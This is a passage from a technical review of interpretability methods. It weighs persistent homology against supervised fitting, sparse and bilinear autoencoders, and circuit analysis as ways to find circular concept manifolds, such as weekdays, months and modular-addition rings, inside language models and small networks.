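The probe needs a lot of labelled data. Modell estimates that it might need tens of thousands of examples for the largest models, unless the researcher first reduces the number of dimensions.

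### A template and a barcode for the same concepts

Neither method includes a comparison with persistent homology. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context is King*, come closest, because they test activations against known shapes and then check the result with a barcode. They wanted to know whether a prompt can rearrange a concept inside a model. They told eight open models that the week now had a scrambled order, for example with Monday after Wednesday, and asked questions such as which day comes two steps after Friday. They took the activation of the prompt's last token about three quarters of the way through the layers and averaged it over 36 questions for each day, which gave one point per day.

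Their main tool, representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience. It compares a table of observed distances with a table of expected ones. The observed distance between two days is one minus the cosine of the angle between their points, after subtracting the average of all the points. The expected distance is the number of steps between the days around the imposed cycle:

T(i, j) = min(|i − j|, N − |i − j|)

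where i and j are positions in the cycle and N is its length. The score is the Spearman correlation between the tables, which depends only on how each ranks the pairs from nearest to farthest. With seven days, seven pairs are one step apart, seven are two and seven are three. Because of these ties, the highest possible score is about 0.94 unless the observed distances tie too.

In Gemma-31B, the points scored 0.87 against the imposed order and −0.03 against the normal week. In Qwen-27B, they scored 0.67 and −0.01. In the smaller Qwen-9B, they largely kept the normal order, scoring 0.10 against the imposed order and 0.44 against the normal one. A barcode would be of little use here because it ignores which day is at which position.

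To test whether such scores could arise by chance, David and Fomin shuffled the day labels among the points 2,000 times for each of ten scrambled orders, recalculating the score each time. Shuffling leaves the points in place and breaks only their connection to the order. Every order passed in both large models, with p-values of at most 0.005 in Gemma-31B and 0.008 in Qwen-27B. The p-values for seven days can't be much smaller, because 14 of the 5,040 possible labellings are rotations or reflections of the right one and score just as well. For concepts with twelve members, such as the months, no shuffle reached the observed score.

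This null model is simple and makes few assumptions, but it doesn't work for a barcode, which needs a comparison with different points.

The researchers also changed the kind of shape. When they told the models that a set of unrelated nouns formed a family tree, the points were ordered by depth in the tree. When they imposed a tree on the weekdays, the ring disappeared and the points were again ordered by depth, with a correlation of 0.67 in Gemma-31B and 0.68 in Qwen-27B.

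David and Fomin used the barcode to check this difference. In Gemma-31B, the longest H1 bar for nouns in an imposed cycle was 11.5 times as long as the longest bar for the same number of random points. In the much smaller Gemma-E2B, the ratio was 8.4. For nouns in an imposed tree, the ratio was only 2.0 in Gemma-31B, which David and Fomin count as no more than the random level, but it was 4.7 in Qwen-27B. They describe the Qwen result as a weaker separation but give no figure for Qwen's cycle, so readers can't tell how large the separation is. Qwen's ratio for the tree is also more than half of Gemma-E2B's ratio for the cycle, although an ideal tree contains no loop.

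David and Fomin call the barcode a confirmatory diagnostic because, with seven to twelve points, it contains very few bars. The multiples may also be misleading, because the random points had the same number of dimensions as the activations. If that means the thousands of dimensions of the full activation space, the random points would be almost equally far apart, and their loops would fill in nearly as soon as they formed. A bar from the activations could then be many times longer than the random points' bars and still be short.

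If the order of the items is known, we can also check whether a ring closes more simply, by dividing the distance between the last and first items by the typical distance between neighbours. For arbitrary nouns in Gemma-31B, this ratio was 2.7 when the prompt gave a plain numbered list and 1.06 when the prompt added that the last item leads back to the first. The ratio therefore gives much of the information a barcode would, provided that someone has labelled the first and last items.

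David and Fomin then used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. If the prompt asked what follows Monday, for example, they replaced Monday's activation with Friday's and checked whether the answer became the day after Friday. They did this for all 42 ordered pairs of different days under two scrambled orders. In Gemma-31B, patching at the right layer always produced the day that followed the patched-in day in the scrambled order, and the normal successor appeared only at the chance rate of 0.14. Under the normal order, the same patch always produced the normal successor. Random vectors of the same size changed the answer only at the chance rate.

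The experiment shows that the model uses the activation to identify the day and combines it with the order in the prompt, but not that the model uses the ring. The patch replaces everything in the activation at the day's token, not just its position on a circle, and the researchers measured the ring at a different token. A model that found Friday in the prompt's list and copied the next item would pass the test too. That explanation fits another result. Without written reasoning, even the large models became less accurate when the question required more than one step through the scrambled week. David and Fomin accept that they haven't shown the shape itself to be the cause.

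### Shapes nobody proposed

The main objection to supervised fitting is that it can only test a hypothesis that someone has already thought of. In the scrambled week example, a researcher who didn't know about the new order and tested Gemma-31B's points against the normal week would get a score of −0.03 and might conclude that there was no ring. A barcode would still show the loop. The researcher could try every circular order of seven days, but twelve months have almost 20 million orders, and the best of those would fit fairly well by chance.

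One shape on a list will always fit best, even if none of them is right. In Tiblias and colleagues' experiments on the time of day, the circle ranked first in all seven models in the resampling analysis. Yet the researchers report that they couldn't recover a well-organised shape at the end of the prompt, although they found a clear circle earlier, at the token for the time itself. The circle scored 1.21 with the real labels and 0.99 with shuffled ones in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and 1.04 and 0.98 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

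The circle also has an advantage when the data have no structure. If a map put every pair of points the same distance apart, it would contain no information about the labels. The lowest possible stress would then be 1 − (mean distance)² / (mean squared distance), which is about 0.19 for points spread evenly around a circle and 0.33 for points spread evenly along a line. The circle's stress is lower because the distances between its points vary less, so equal distances fit them better. A fair comparison would therefore measure each shape against its own score with shuffled labels, as well as against the other shapes.

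Supporters of the method can point out that Tiblias and colleagues did more than pick the shape with the lowest stress. They ranked the shapes on repeated splits of the data and tested whether the differences in rank were larger than chance would produce. For most tasks, the top shape was not clearly better than the next three. With 500 random resamples, it was significantly better on every task but one. The exception had only two labels, warm and cold months, which fit almost any shape equally well. But the resamples all reuse the same data, and the researchers chose how many to draw. With enough of them, even a tiny consistent lead becomes significant, as the time-of-day circle's did. The test also can't show whether the best shape on the list fits well. Shuffling the labels is a better safeguard, and it revealed the weakness of that circle.

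Interventions are a better reply, because they test whether the model uses what the fit found. Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, only in the directions their method had identified. Accuracy fell on the three tasks they tested, even when the noise covered only two directions. Noise in random directions had no detectable effect until it covered about a hundred. The chosen directions therefore contain information the model needs. That would also be true if the dates formed a semicircle or an irregular curve in those directions, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the subspace than for the shape. A good fit to the labelled days also doesn't show whether the model uses the positions between them, which *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines.

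These checks can protect a researcher from a false winner, but they can't add the right shape to the list or supply labels for a variable that nobody has noticed. Tiblias and colleagues say that their method tests candidate hypotheses and doesn't discover entirely new ones. They suggest that researchers should think of new shapes when no candidate clearly wins.

Some researchers who study known shapes want a way to find unknown ones. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a language model counts to break lines of text, calls for methods that discover geometric structures without supervision. But its proposal is to extend dictionary learning, with no mention of persistent homology. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) already reports that grouping SAE features without labels recovers known manifolds and reveals new ones, so researchers have an alternative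 to topology even where supervised fitting can't help.

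## The view that sparse dictionaries already do the searching

Interpretability researchers who want to find structure without labels mostly train sparse dictionaries, with good reason. Nobody has to choose a concept before training an SAE. Sharkey and colleagues describe dictionary learning as a self-supervised search for vectors that carry the same information across many inputs. To compute a barcode, somebody first has to choose the points, as the researchers did with their twelve month prompts for Mistral 7B. An SAE can be trained on activations from ordinary text, where the months are mixed with thousands of other concepts.

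SAEs can also be trained on a lot of text. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs for three layers of Mistral 7B on more than a billion tokens. Recording the activations took about 60 hours and training took another 36, on a single GPU. For GPT-2 small, they didn't need to train any SAEs because another researcher had already released them for every layer.

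SAE features are also easy to use because, unlike bars in a barcode, they are directions that a researcher can remove, amplify or trace through a circuit. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, researchers have used SAEs to debug deployed models and to pick out candidate biomarkers from a model trained on epigenetic data. On this view, persistent homology would be a second search method for a field that already has one. The best evidence for this view is that researchers originally found the weekday circle with an SAE.

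### How the weekday circle turned up

Engels and colleagues' search relies on how an SAE represents a circle. Two directions can span the circle's plane, but both would have to be active for almost every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. An SAE with spare entries instead learns many directions around the circle, each for a short arc. When Engels and colleagues checked this on artificial data, an SAE with two entries used both for every point on a circle, while one with ten spread them around the circle and used only a few at a time.

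Neighbouring directions on a circle are similar, so Engels and colleagues grouped decoder directions by cosine similarity. For Mistral 7B, they linked each of 65,536 directions to its two most similar ones, dropped every link with a cosine below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. This method can put a whole circle in one cluster. For example, if the directions for the seven days of the week are evenly spaced in a plane, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62 and stay linked. Monday and Thursday have a cosine of −0.90, but they end up in the same cluster because Tuesday and Wednesday connect them.

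The procedure is close to a calculation of H0. Two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of at least 0.5 exactly when they are no more than 1 apart. Apart from the limit of two links per direction, the clusters are therefore the connected components of a Vietoris–Rips complex at r = 1. Persistent homology would also cover other scales and detect loops. The choice of scale mattered, because all the features merged into one cluster when the researchers lowered the cosine threshold far enough, and every feature stood alone when they raised it far enough. The weekday cluster existed over a fairly wide range in between.

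The next step rebuilds the activations from one cluster G at a time. The researchers ran the SAE on a large set of activations and kept only the cluster's own terms of the sum,

x̂_G = Σ cᵢfᵢ, for i in G

They ignored any activation for which no entry in the cluster was active. This removes most of the information a token carries besides the concept in question, much as a map fitted to date labels does, but it doesn't require labels. Finally, they projected the rebuilt points onto pairs of principal components and looked at the plots.

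| Model and layer | SAE features | Clusters | Clusters inspected by hand | Interpretable circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 7 | about 25,000 | 1,000 | about 500 | days, months, years of the 20th century |
| Mistral 7B, layer 8 | 65,536 | about 2,700 | about 2,000 | days, months |

The GPT-2 clusters came from spectral clustering, a standard method that was difficult to run on the larger dictionary. In all, about 2,500 plots yielded five circles, which represent only three concepts. Anyone asked to list circular variables would probably have named days and months. But the search also found words that a fit to calendar labels would have left out. In Mistral's weekday plot, "weekend" sits between Saturday and Sunday, and in its month plot, "winter" sits between December and January.

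Engels and colleagues say they don't know why they found so few interpretable multi-dimensional features. They may have failed to understand some of the clusters they saw, or most such features may need more than two dimensions. The clustering may also be too weak, or there may not be many to find. If there are few, a better detector of circles would find little more. If the clustering is too weak, a barcode calculated from the same clusters would have the same problem. The case for persistent homology is strongest if the researchers looked at unfamiliar rings and didn't recognise them.

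The circles in the plots usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first measured how strongly the cluster was active, so the researchers describe the overall shape as a cone. A cone that reaches its tip has no hole, since a loop around it can slide to the tip and shrink to a point. An analyst calculating a barcode from the rebuilt points would therefore have to scale them all to the same length, or measure distance by angle, before the ring could produce a long bar.

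### Scores for irreducibility

Inspecting thousands of plots is slow, and Engels and colleagues also wanted to define what makes a feature truly multi-dimensional. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts, a and b, that make it either separable or a mixture. A feature is separable if a and b are statistically independent, which means p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Their example is latitude and longitude, since knowing one gives little information about the other. A feature is a mixture if its points fall into groups that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. A feature for the breed of a dog might be a mixture, with a separate direction for each breed. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

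Real activations never meet such definitions exactly, so the researchers turned each into a score. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is the mutual information, the amount that knowing a tells one about b, and the minimum runs over all rotations. To estimate it in two dimensions, they tried 1,000 angles and counted points in a grid of 40 by 40 cells. The mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²] )

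The direction v and the offset c define a narrow band across the cloud. The index is the largest share of points that any such band can hold. The researchers set ε to 0.1. With that setting, the fullest band holds about 22% of points spread evenly around a circle centred on the origin. If half the points lay on a straight line, a band along that line would hold at least half of all the points.

An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M. The researchers ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by S × (1 − M), averaged over several pairs of principal components. The days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th, so someone who looked at only the top 30 plots, rather than all 1,000, would have found all three circles. But the ranking is rather sensitive to the formula for combining the scores. Under another formula the researchers tried, the months fell to 105th. The researchers had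 also already spotted the circles by eye, so the ranking shows only that the scores agree with a human observer on three known cases.

More importantly for the comparison with topology, neither score measures holes. An evenly filled disc and a semicircle both count as irreducible, though neither has a hole. In the disc, an extreme value of one coordinate rules out extreme values of the other. The two coordinates share about 0.21 bits of information at any rotation, so the disc isn't separable, and it isn't a mixture either. A high rank suggests that two dimensions belong together, but somebody still has to look at the plot to see whether the points form a ring.

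### Capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE that rebuilds activations accurately must preserve the weekday circle in some form. How the SAE divides up the circle determines whether a researcher can find it among tens of thousands of entries. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, by researchers from the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities, distinguishes three possibilities.

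The tidiest is capture, in which the same small set of features rebuilds every point on the manifold:

‖x − (c₁f₁ + … + c_k f_k)‖ ≤ ε for every x on the manifold

The number of features, k, may be no larger than the dimension of the flat space around the manifold, which is two for a circle. All k features stay active, and only their strengths change from Monday to Tuesday. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the manifold with little overlap, so there might be one feature for each day. In dilution, several overlapping features are active at every point, the active set changes gradually along the curve, and no small set accounts for the whole manifold.

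The experiment to find when each occurs used artificial activations built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, tori and Möbius strips of various proportions. Each activation was a 128-dimensional sum of points from four of the shapes. The SAEs trained on these activations had 512 entries, and the number that could be active at once varied from 3 to 25. Capture was best when about four could be active. With fewer, the SAE shattered the shapes across unrelated sets of features, and with many more it diluted them. Nobody knows how many manifolds contribute to a typical language model activation, so there is no reliable way to choose the best setting for an SAE trained on a language model.

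The researchers then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens. They traced out known concepts with sets of prompts, such as 420 sentences giving a time and a day of the week, and 199 giving a year. For each concept they added features one at a time, choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. Two or three features would have been enough for most of these shapes if the SAEs had captured the manifolds, but accuracy kept rising well beyond that number before it levelled off. The SAEs had diluted the manifolds across many partly redundant features.

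The individual features were still meaningful. Among the features for calendar years, some became active every ten years and so encoded the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. But each feature alone shows only a fragment of the curve, which weakens the claim that dictionary entries come ready to use. The researchers suggest that this is also why steering with single features is often ineffective or brittle. Adding more of one feature moves the activation along a straight line, which soon leaves a curved manifold.

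### Grouping features by when they are active

If SAEs scatter a manifold over many features, finding it requires a reliable way to regroup those features. Engels and colleagues used cosine similarity, which the Goodfire study found inadequate. When features capture a manifold, the directions that span a plane may be nearly perpendicular. When they shatter it, features for distant parts of a curve need not point in similar directions.

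The Goodfire researchers compared five measures of similarity, using colours, days and temperature as test concepts. They used labels to select the three best features for each concept, and checked whether each measure rated features of the same concept as more alike than features of different concepts. Cosine similarity and the correlation between activation strengths both failed. The clearest results came from conditional co-activation, which is the probability that one feature is active when another is, and from the model described below.

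The test used only nine features, and it may be harsher on cosine similarity than Engels and colleagues' search was. Their search can put two dissimilar features in the same cluster if a chain of similar features connects them. If the three selected weekday features were for Monday, Thursday and Saturday, no two would be neighbours on the circle and their cosines would be low, but features for the missing days might still link them. Cosine clustering did recover the weekday circle in two models. Engels and colleagues had expected better results from combining it with a measure of how often features are active together.

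Simple counts of joint activity have their own weakness. Two features may be active together because their concepts tend to appear in the same texts, or because both accompany a third. To separate direct links from indirect ones, the Goodfire researchers borrowed the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. It records each feature as sᵢ = +1 if it is active and −1 if it isn't, and gives each pattern of activity the probability

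p(s) ∝ exp( Σ_{i<j} J_ij sᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ )

The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The coupling J_ij measures the direct link between features i and j, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent given all the others. With the others fixed, feature j being active multiplies the odds that feature i is active by exp(4J_ij). A coupling of −0.5, for example, cuts the odds to about a seventh.

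The signs of the couplings help show how the SAE has represented a manifold. Couplings are positive between features that capture the manifold, which are always active together, and negative between features that shatter it, which exclude one another. Dilution gives both signs. The search therefore groups features by the size of their couplings, ignoring sign, so a feature for Monday and one for Thursday can be grouped together because they are never active at the same time. A final check keeps only groups whose activity varies mainly in a few dimensions.

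This use of exclusion is clever, but exclusion is hard to measure for rare features. If two unrelated features are each active at one token in 10,000, they should coincide about once in 100 million tokens. In a smaller sample they will probably never coincide, so they will look mutually exclusive, as features for two different days of the week do. The method also has many couplings to estimate, because the 32,768 features in the SAE that the researchers searched form about 537 million pairs.

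On the artificial data, the couplings recovered the groups well at intermediate settings. On Llama-3.1-8B, the search returned groups for temperature, colours and political bias, all of which the researchers had previously identified with labels. They do not report a group for the days of the week. The search also found a manifold that nobody had described before, which is not a ring and runs along degrees of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. The researchers present it as a hypothesis, but it is the best evidence so far that a dictionary can lead to an unlabelled shape.

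They also say that recovering manifolds from a finished SAE is possible but "unreliable", because features with mixed roles blur the pattern of joint activity. They found dilution in Llama-3.1-8B, which, unlike capture and shattering, doesn't produce well-defined groups. They regard the search as a workaround until somebody designs a dictionary whose basic entries are shapes.

### Bilinear autoencoders

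Bilinear autoencoders are an attempt at such a dictionary. Where an SAE entry measures a single direction, an entry in a bilinear autoencoder, called a latent, is a quadratic function of the activation:

z = xᵀWx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

The vectors v are perpendicular directions, and the numbers λ are their weights. With two directions and both weights equal to 1, z is the squared distance from the origin in the plane they span. If the seven weekdays lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin in that plane, z is 1 for every day. One latent can therefore respond to the whole circle, which can be plotted using v₁ and v₂ as axes.

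*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) trains an autoencoder to rebuild the table of products xxᵀ instead of the activation x. In the version it recommends for finding manifolds, all the latents share one pool of directions, and at most 0.1% of the possible links between latents and directions can be non-zero. Training therefore groups the directions, and no clustering is needed afterwards. In the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, five dimensions were enough to describe most of the latents at layer 18 well. These grouped latents also rebuilt the activations more accurately than latents restricted to one direction each.

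Dooms and colleagues describe four common patterns among the latents: cones, clusters, interpolations and opposed subsets. One latent places uses of the word "drug" among coffee, smoking and alcohol, and another is positive or negative depending on whether "in" precedes a time or a place. None of these patterns is a ring, but an earlier paper by two members of the same team, *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025), shows an off-centre circle for the first digits of a year. In both papers, the researchers identified the shapes by eye after projecting activations onto a latent's main directions. A latent with two main directions guarantees a plane but no particular shape within it, because a disc or a few scattered clusters could activate it just as well. Dooms and colleagues leave causal tests of the latents to future work.

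Their stability results are the most useful for a comparison with topology. When they changed only the strength of the sparsity penalty, individual latents agreed by just 15–50% between autoencoders, but the spaces the latents spanned agreed by more than 90% for similar penalties. The Goodfire researchers found something similar in ordinary SAEs, where individual features matched poorly between SAEs but the SAEs' activity on the points of a known manifold was highly consistent. If the dictionary entries depend on the training run and the geometry mostly doesn't, it makes sense to describe the geometry directly.

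### Judging the shape of a group

Each of these searches returns a group of features, or a latent, with a low-dimensional point cloud, but none automatically tests whether the cloud has a hole. Engels and colleagues' scores measure irreducibility, and the Goodfire search checks that a group has few dimensions. People then judge the shape by looking at plots or comparing them with labels. Persistent homology could instead search thousands of clusters for those with a long H1 bar, whether or not anyone recognises the concept. It also suits these clouds better than it suits seven averaged weekdays, because a cluster's features may be active at thousands of tokens, which gives the barcode enough short bars to show how long a chance loop can be.

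In an appendix, the Goodfire researchers consider the Vietoris–Rips complex for dictionaries whose entries are points on a manifold instead of directions. They note that with enough well-placed points, the complex would recover a manifold's components and loops. They set such dictionaries aside because each activation is a sum of several concepts, and each point would stand for one particular combination of them. So at least one group working on unlabelled manifolds knows the construction well. Its objection to using points as dictionary entries doesn't rule out computing a barcode for a point cloud that a dictionary of directions has already separated from the rest.

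But such a barcode would depend heavily on the dictionary. Suppose a cluster is missing its Saturday features, so the rebuilt cloud contains only six of the seven evenly spaced days. The ring now closes at r = 1.56 instead of 0.87 and still fills in at 1.95, which cuts the bar's length from 1.08 to 0.39. If the Friday features are missing too, the remaining days join across the gap only when every other pair has also joined, so there is no H1 bar, even though someone looking at the plot would still see most of a circle.

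## The view that a bar does not identify a circuit

Suppose a cluster of SAE features gives a clean point cloud whose barcode contains one long H1 bar. The bar's two ends describe the cloud as a whole. They don't give a direction in which to push an activation, identify the attention head that arranged the points in a ring, or show whether any later part of the network depends on that arrangement. On this view, circuit researchers rarely use persistent homology because it leaves most of their work undone.

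People who use topological data analysis often accept that a bar does not identify a circuit. Mechanistic Validity's *E09 — Persistent Homology*, the documentation for a tool that computes barcodes of activations, states that the tool can't establish what a loop means without information about the task. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) calls its approach "observational rather than interventional". The paper studies small networks trained to add two numbers modulo a prime p, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by p. Such networks often show grokking, in which they memorise the training examples first and only much later, rather suddenly, learn to answer new ones.

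Each number has an embedding, the vector that the network assigns to it before any computation. In a transformer with p = 197, the longest H1 bar of the 197 embeddings stayed near 0.08 while the network memorised, and rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as the network began to generalise. When Tang and colleagues scrambled so many of the training answers that the network never generalised, the signal disappeared. The barcode therefore shows when the network finds a general solution. To study the solution itself, they used Fourier analysis to find the few frequencies the circuit relies on.

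A barcode can't identify such a frequency, because it doesn't depend on the order of the numbers around a ring. If the network uses frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p. Because p is prime, every k from 1 to p − 1 puts the numbers at the same p evenly spaced points, but in a different order. For example, with seven weekdays and k = 2, the ring would run Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. Networks usually combine several frequencies, which gives a more complicated cloud, but multiplying them all by the same nonzero number modulo p still gives the same set of points.

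Persistent homology can also serve the more modest purpose of checking a plot. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) used it to test whether loops seen in a network's principal components were an artefact of the projection. The longest H1 bar, computed in the full activation space, grew sharply as the network generalised and was much longer than in random point clouds. This supports the plots, but showing that the positions around the loop matched the numbers required the true labels.

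### From a bar to a circuit

To get from a long bar to a circuit, a researcher would have to do roughly five things:

1. Find a loop of points that accounts for the bar.
2. Give every input an angle along the loop.
3. Use the angles to find a plane in activation space that contains the ring.
4. Rotate activations in that plane and see how the output changes.
5. Trace which components write to the plane and which ones read from it.

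Software for persistent homology can return a loop along with the bar, but different loops can represent the same bar. In the example of seven weekdays on a circle of radius 1, the only loop at r = 1 is the full ring. At r = 1.6, points two steps apart are also joined, so the four-sided loop from Monday to Wednesday to Friday to Sunday and back represents the bar equally well, although it skips three days. The two loops count as the same because the solid triangles between them let one slide onto the other. A researcher therefore shouldn't conclude that Tuesday matters less because the software left it out.

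Circular coordinates avoid this problem by giving an angle to every point. De Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson introduced them in *Persistent Cohomology and Circular Coordinates* (2009). They use cohomology, which produces the same barcode as homology but describes each loop by numbers on the edges instead of by a list of points. One can picture a cut across the ring between Sunday and Monday. Every edge that crosses the cut in the forward direction gets the number 1, and every other edge gets 0. Adding up the numbers along any walk then shows how many times the walk went around the hole. To be consistent, the numbers α must satisfy

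α(ab) + α(bc) = α(ac)

for every solid triangle abc, since walking around a filled triangle doesn't go around the hole. An assignment with this property is a cocycle.

The software doesn't know where to place a cut, so it finds a cocycle by calculation, with an algorithm that de Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson credit to Dmitriy Morozov. Barcodes require arithmetic in which division always works, so the calculation runs modulo a prime such as 47, and a further step converts the result to whole numbers. At this point the angles are useless, because all the change happens at the cut and every point has the same angle. The method therefore spreads the change over the ring. It gives each point a number f and replaces α with

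ᾱ(ab) = α(ab) + f(b) − f(a)

choosing f to make the sum of ᾱ(ab)² over all edges as small as possible. A walk around the ring still adds up to 1, because the f terms cancel.

For the seven days at r = 1, the sum of squares is smallest when f is 0 for Monday, 1/7 for Tuesday, and so on up to 6/7 for Sunday. Every edge then has value 1/7, including the one from Sunday to Monday, where 1 + 0 − 6/7 = 1/7, and the sum of squares falls from 1 to 1/7. Here f is the day's angle as a fraction of a full turn, so the method has recovered the order of the days from distances alone. The starting point and direction are arbitrary. A researcher can look for what the angle means by reading the inputs in order.

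The method can handle long vectors. De Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson made 657 images of a rotating cube, each a list of 120,000 numbers, and recovered the cube's position in its rotation without labels. In another of their examples, with 400 noisy points around a circle, the cocycle of a long bar closely reproduced the true angle, but the cocycle of a short bar, a poor choice of loop, gave an angle that changed mainly around a small gap in the data. Later work made the calculation faster by starting from a small set of landmark points. In one example from *Sparse Circular Coordinates via Principal ℤ-Bundles* (2018), computing the barcode took about 0.4 seconds and smoothing the cocycle took 0.03.

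From here on, persistent homology has nothing more to contribute. The angle θ can serve as a label in an ordinary regression of the activations,

x ≈ m + u cos θ + v sin θ

in which the vectors u and v span the plane of the ring. A flat plane may not be enough. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* compares the curves that other researchers found for dates and colours to the seam of a baseball, and a regression would need extra terms such as cos 2θ and sin 2θ to follow the bends.

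To test whether the model uses the ring, the researcher rotates the part of an activation that lies in the plane and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model adds weekdays as angles, a rotation of 2π/7 at "Monday" should change its answer for three days later from Thursday to Friday. The same rotation in a random plane should have little effect. Engels and colleagues have moved activations around the weekday circle for a similar purpose. An activation in a transformer is the sum of what earlier components have added, so the researcher can also measure how much each one contributes to the plane. Later components that read the ring should have input weights that respond to the plane, and blocking the input they receive from the plane should remove the effect of the rotation.

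The objection is nearly decisive for known variables, because someone with labels can start with the regression. It is weaker for unlabelled variables, where the inferred angle replaces the labels.

### The clock and the pizza

One study does use barcodes to compare circuits, and it concerns two explanations of how networks do modular addition. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. The embeddings formed rings, with the number a at (cos wa, sin wa) for w = 2πk/59. Earlier researchers had shown that some networks then add the angles, as in reading a clock where three hours after ten is one. This requires multiplying coordinates of the two embeddings, since

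cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

and similarly for the sine. The score for each possible answer c is cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is right.

Zhong and colleagues found that other networks seemed to do something else, which they named the pizza algorithm. It takes the midpoint of the two embeddings:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The second factor depends only on the sum, so the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The network therefore has to determine which slice of the disc contains the midpoint. This takes an absolute value instead of a multiplication, which is easier for neurons that replace negative numbers with zero. The score is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The algorithm fails when the two numbers lie opposite each other, because their midpoint is then the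 centre whatever their sum. On a clock face, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ.

The researchers tested the two accounts on one transformer with uniform attention, which gives every token equal weight, and another with ordinary, learnable attention. They kept one ring of embeddings at a time and deleted everything else. In the uniform-attention network, the pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variance in the scores, against about 75% for the clock formula, and accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b. In the learnable-attention network, accuracy didn't depend on the difference. Both networks combined several rings, which corrected the errors of any single one. With three rings, the uniform-attention network answered 91.4% of the problems correctly, up from 32.8% with one, and the other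 network answered all of them.

Both algorithms start from embeddings arranged in the same kind of ring. A barcode of those embeddings would show a loop in either case, so it couldn't reveal which algorithm a network had learned.

### Homology at each layer

Later layers might separate them. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, examined the points for all 3,481 pairs of numbers, layer by layer. They treat modular addition as a map from a torus, the surface of a doughnut, to a circle. A pair of numbers corresponds to two independent angles u and v, which together pick out a point on a torus, and the answer is the single angle u + v:

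(cos u, sin u, cos v, sin v) → (cos(u + v), sin(u + v))

They hypothesize that every network they studied approximates this map, but that different networks do so through different intermediate shapes. Betti numbers, which count a shape's components, loops and voids, distinguish the three main candidates.

| Shape | Components | Loops | Voids | What the network would have done with the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
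| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 | kept the two angles separate |
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 | added the two embeddings, as in the pizza account |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 | combined the angles into their sum, as in the clock account |

The researchers could also predict the shape in the first layer. Other work had found that a neuron there, before negative values become zero, is close to

N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

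where φ and ψ are fixed for each neuron. If φ = ψ, this equals

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

The whole group of neurons then depends only on the two coordinates of E_a + E_b, and the cloud is a disc. If φ and ψ vary independently, the neurons depend on all four coordinates of the torus. Such neurons can't produce the clock's circle because they never multiply a term in a by a term in b.

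To test the predictions, the researchers trained four kinds of network with one to three layers, 100 times for each kind and depth. Two were the transformers, one with uniform attention and one with learnable attention. The other two had no attention; one added the embeddings and the other concatenated them. The researchers used a Fourier transform to find each neuron's frequency, grouped the neurons by frequency, and computed persistent homology for each group at each layer and for the output scores.

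In the first layer, the two transformers and the network that added the embeddings mostly had discs, while the network that placed the embeddings side by side had a torus. From the second layer on, the first three had discs or circles, and the torus in the fourth turned directly into a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the transformers with uniform and learnable attention carry out the same algorithm, contrary to Zhong and colleagues' claim that they learn different circuits. Even a clock network they downloaded from the earlier study had a disc in its first layer.

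This result counts against the view that a bar gives no information about a circuit. Each barcode comes from a known group of neurons at a known layer, so a change from disc to circle shows roughly where the network combines the two numbers. The result is also relevant to a dispute about mechanism, and the researchers could repeat the measurement over hundreds of networks without inspecting each one.

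The barcodes supplied only part of the evidence. The researchers chose the neurons with a Fourier transform, which was the right tool because they knew that the task was periodic. A disc has the same Betti numbers as a line, a solid ball or a shapeless blob, so the evidence for a disc comes mainly from the formula for the neurons and from principal components, two of which explained more than 99% of the variance. The barcodes were also sometimes misleading. Some output scores appeared to form a disc, but in every such case that the researchers checked by hand, there was a hole too small for persistent homology to detect.

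The claim that the circuits are the same is less certain than the claim that they pass through the same shapes. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared where neurons were most active across many trained networks, using a statistic that is zero for identical distributions. The statistic was about 0.02 to 0.03 between the two kinds of transformer, and at least 0.17 between either of them and the network that placed the embeddings side by side. The same statistic was about 0.77 between the two kinds of transformer on one of Zhong and colleagues' measures, which compares how sensitive the output is to each of the two embeddings. Individual networks of the two kinds overlapped on that measure, but the averages clearly differed.

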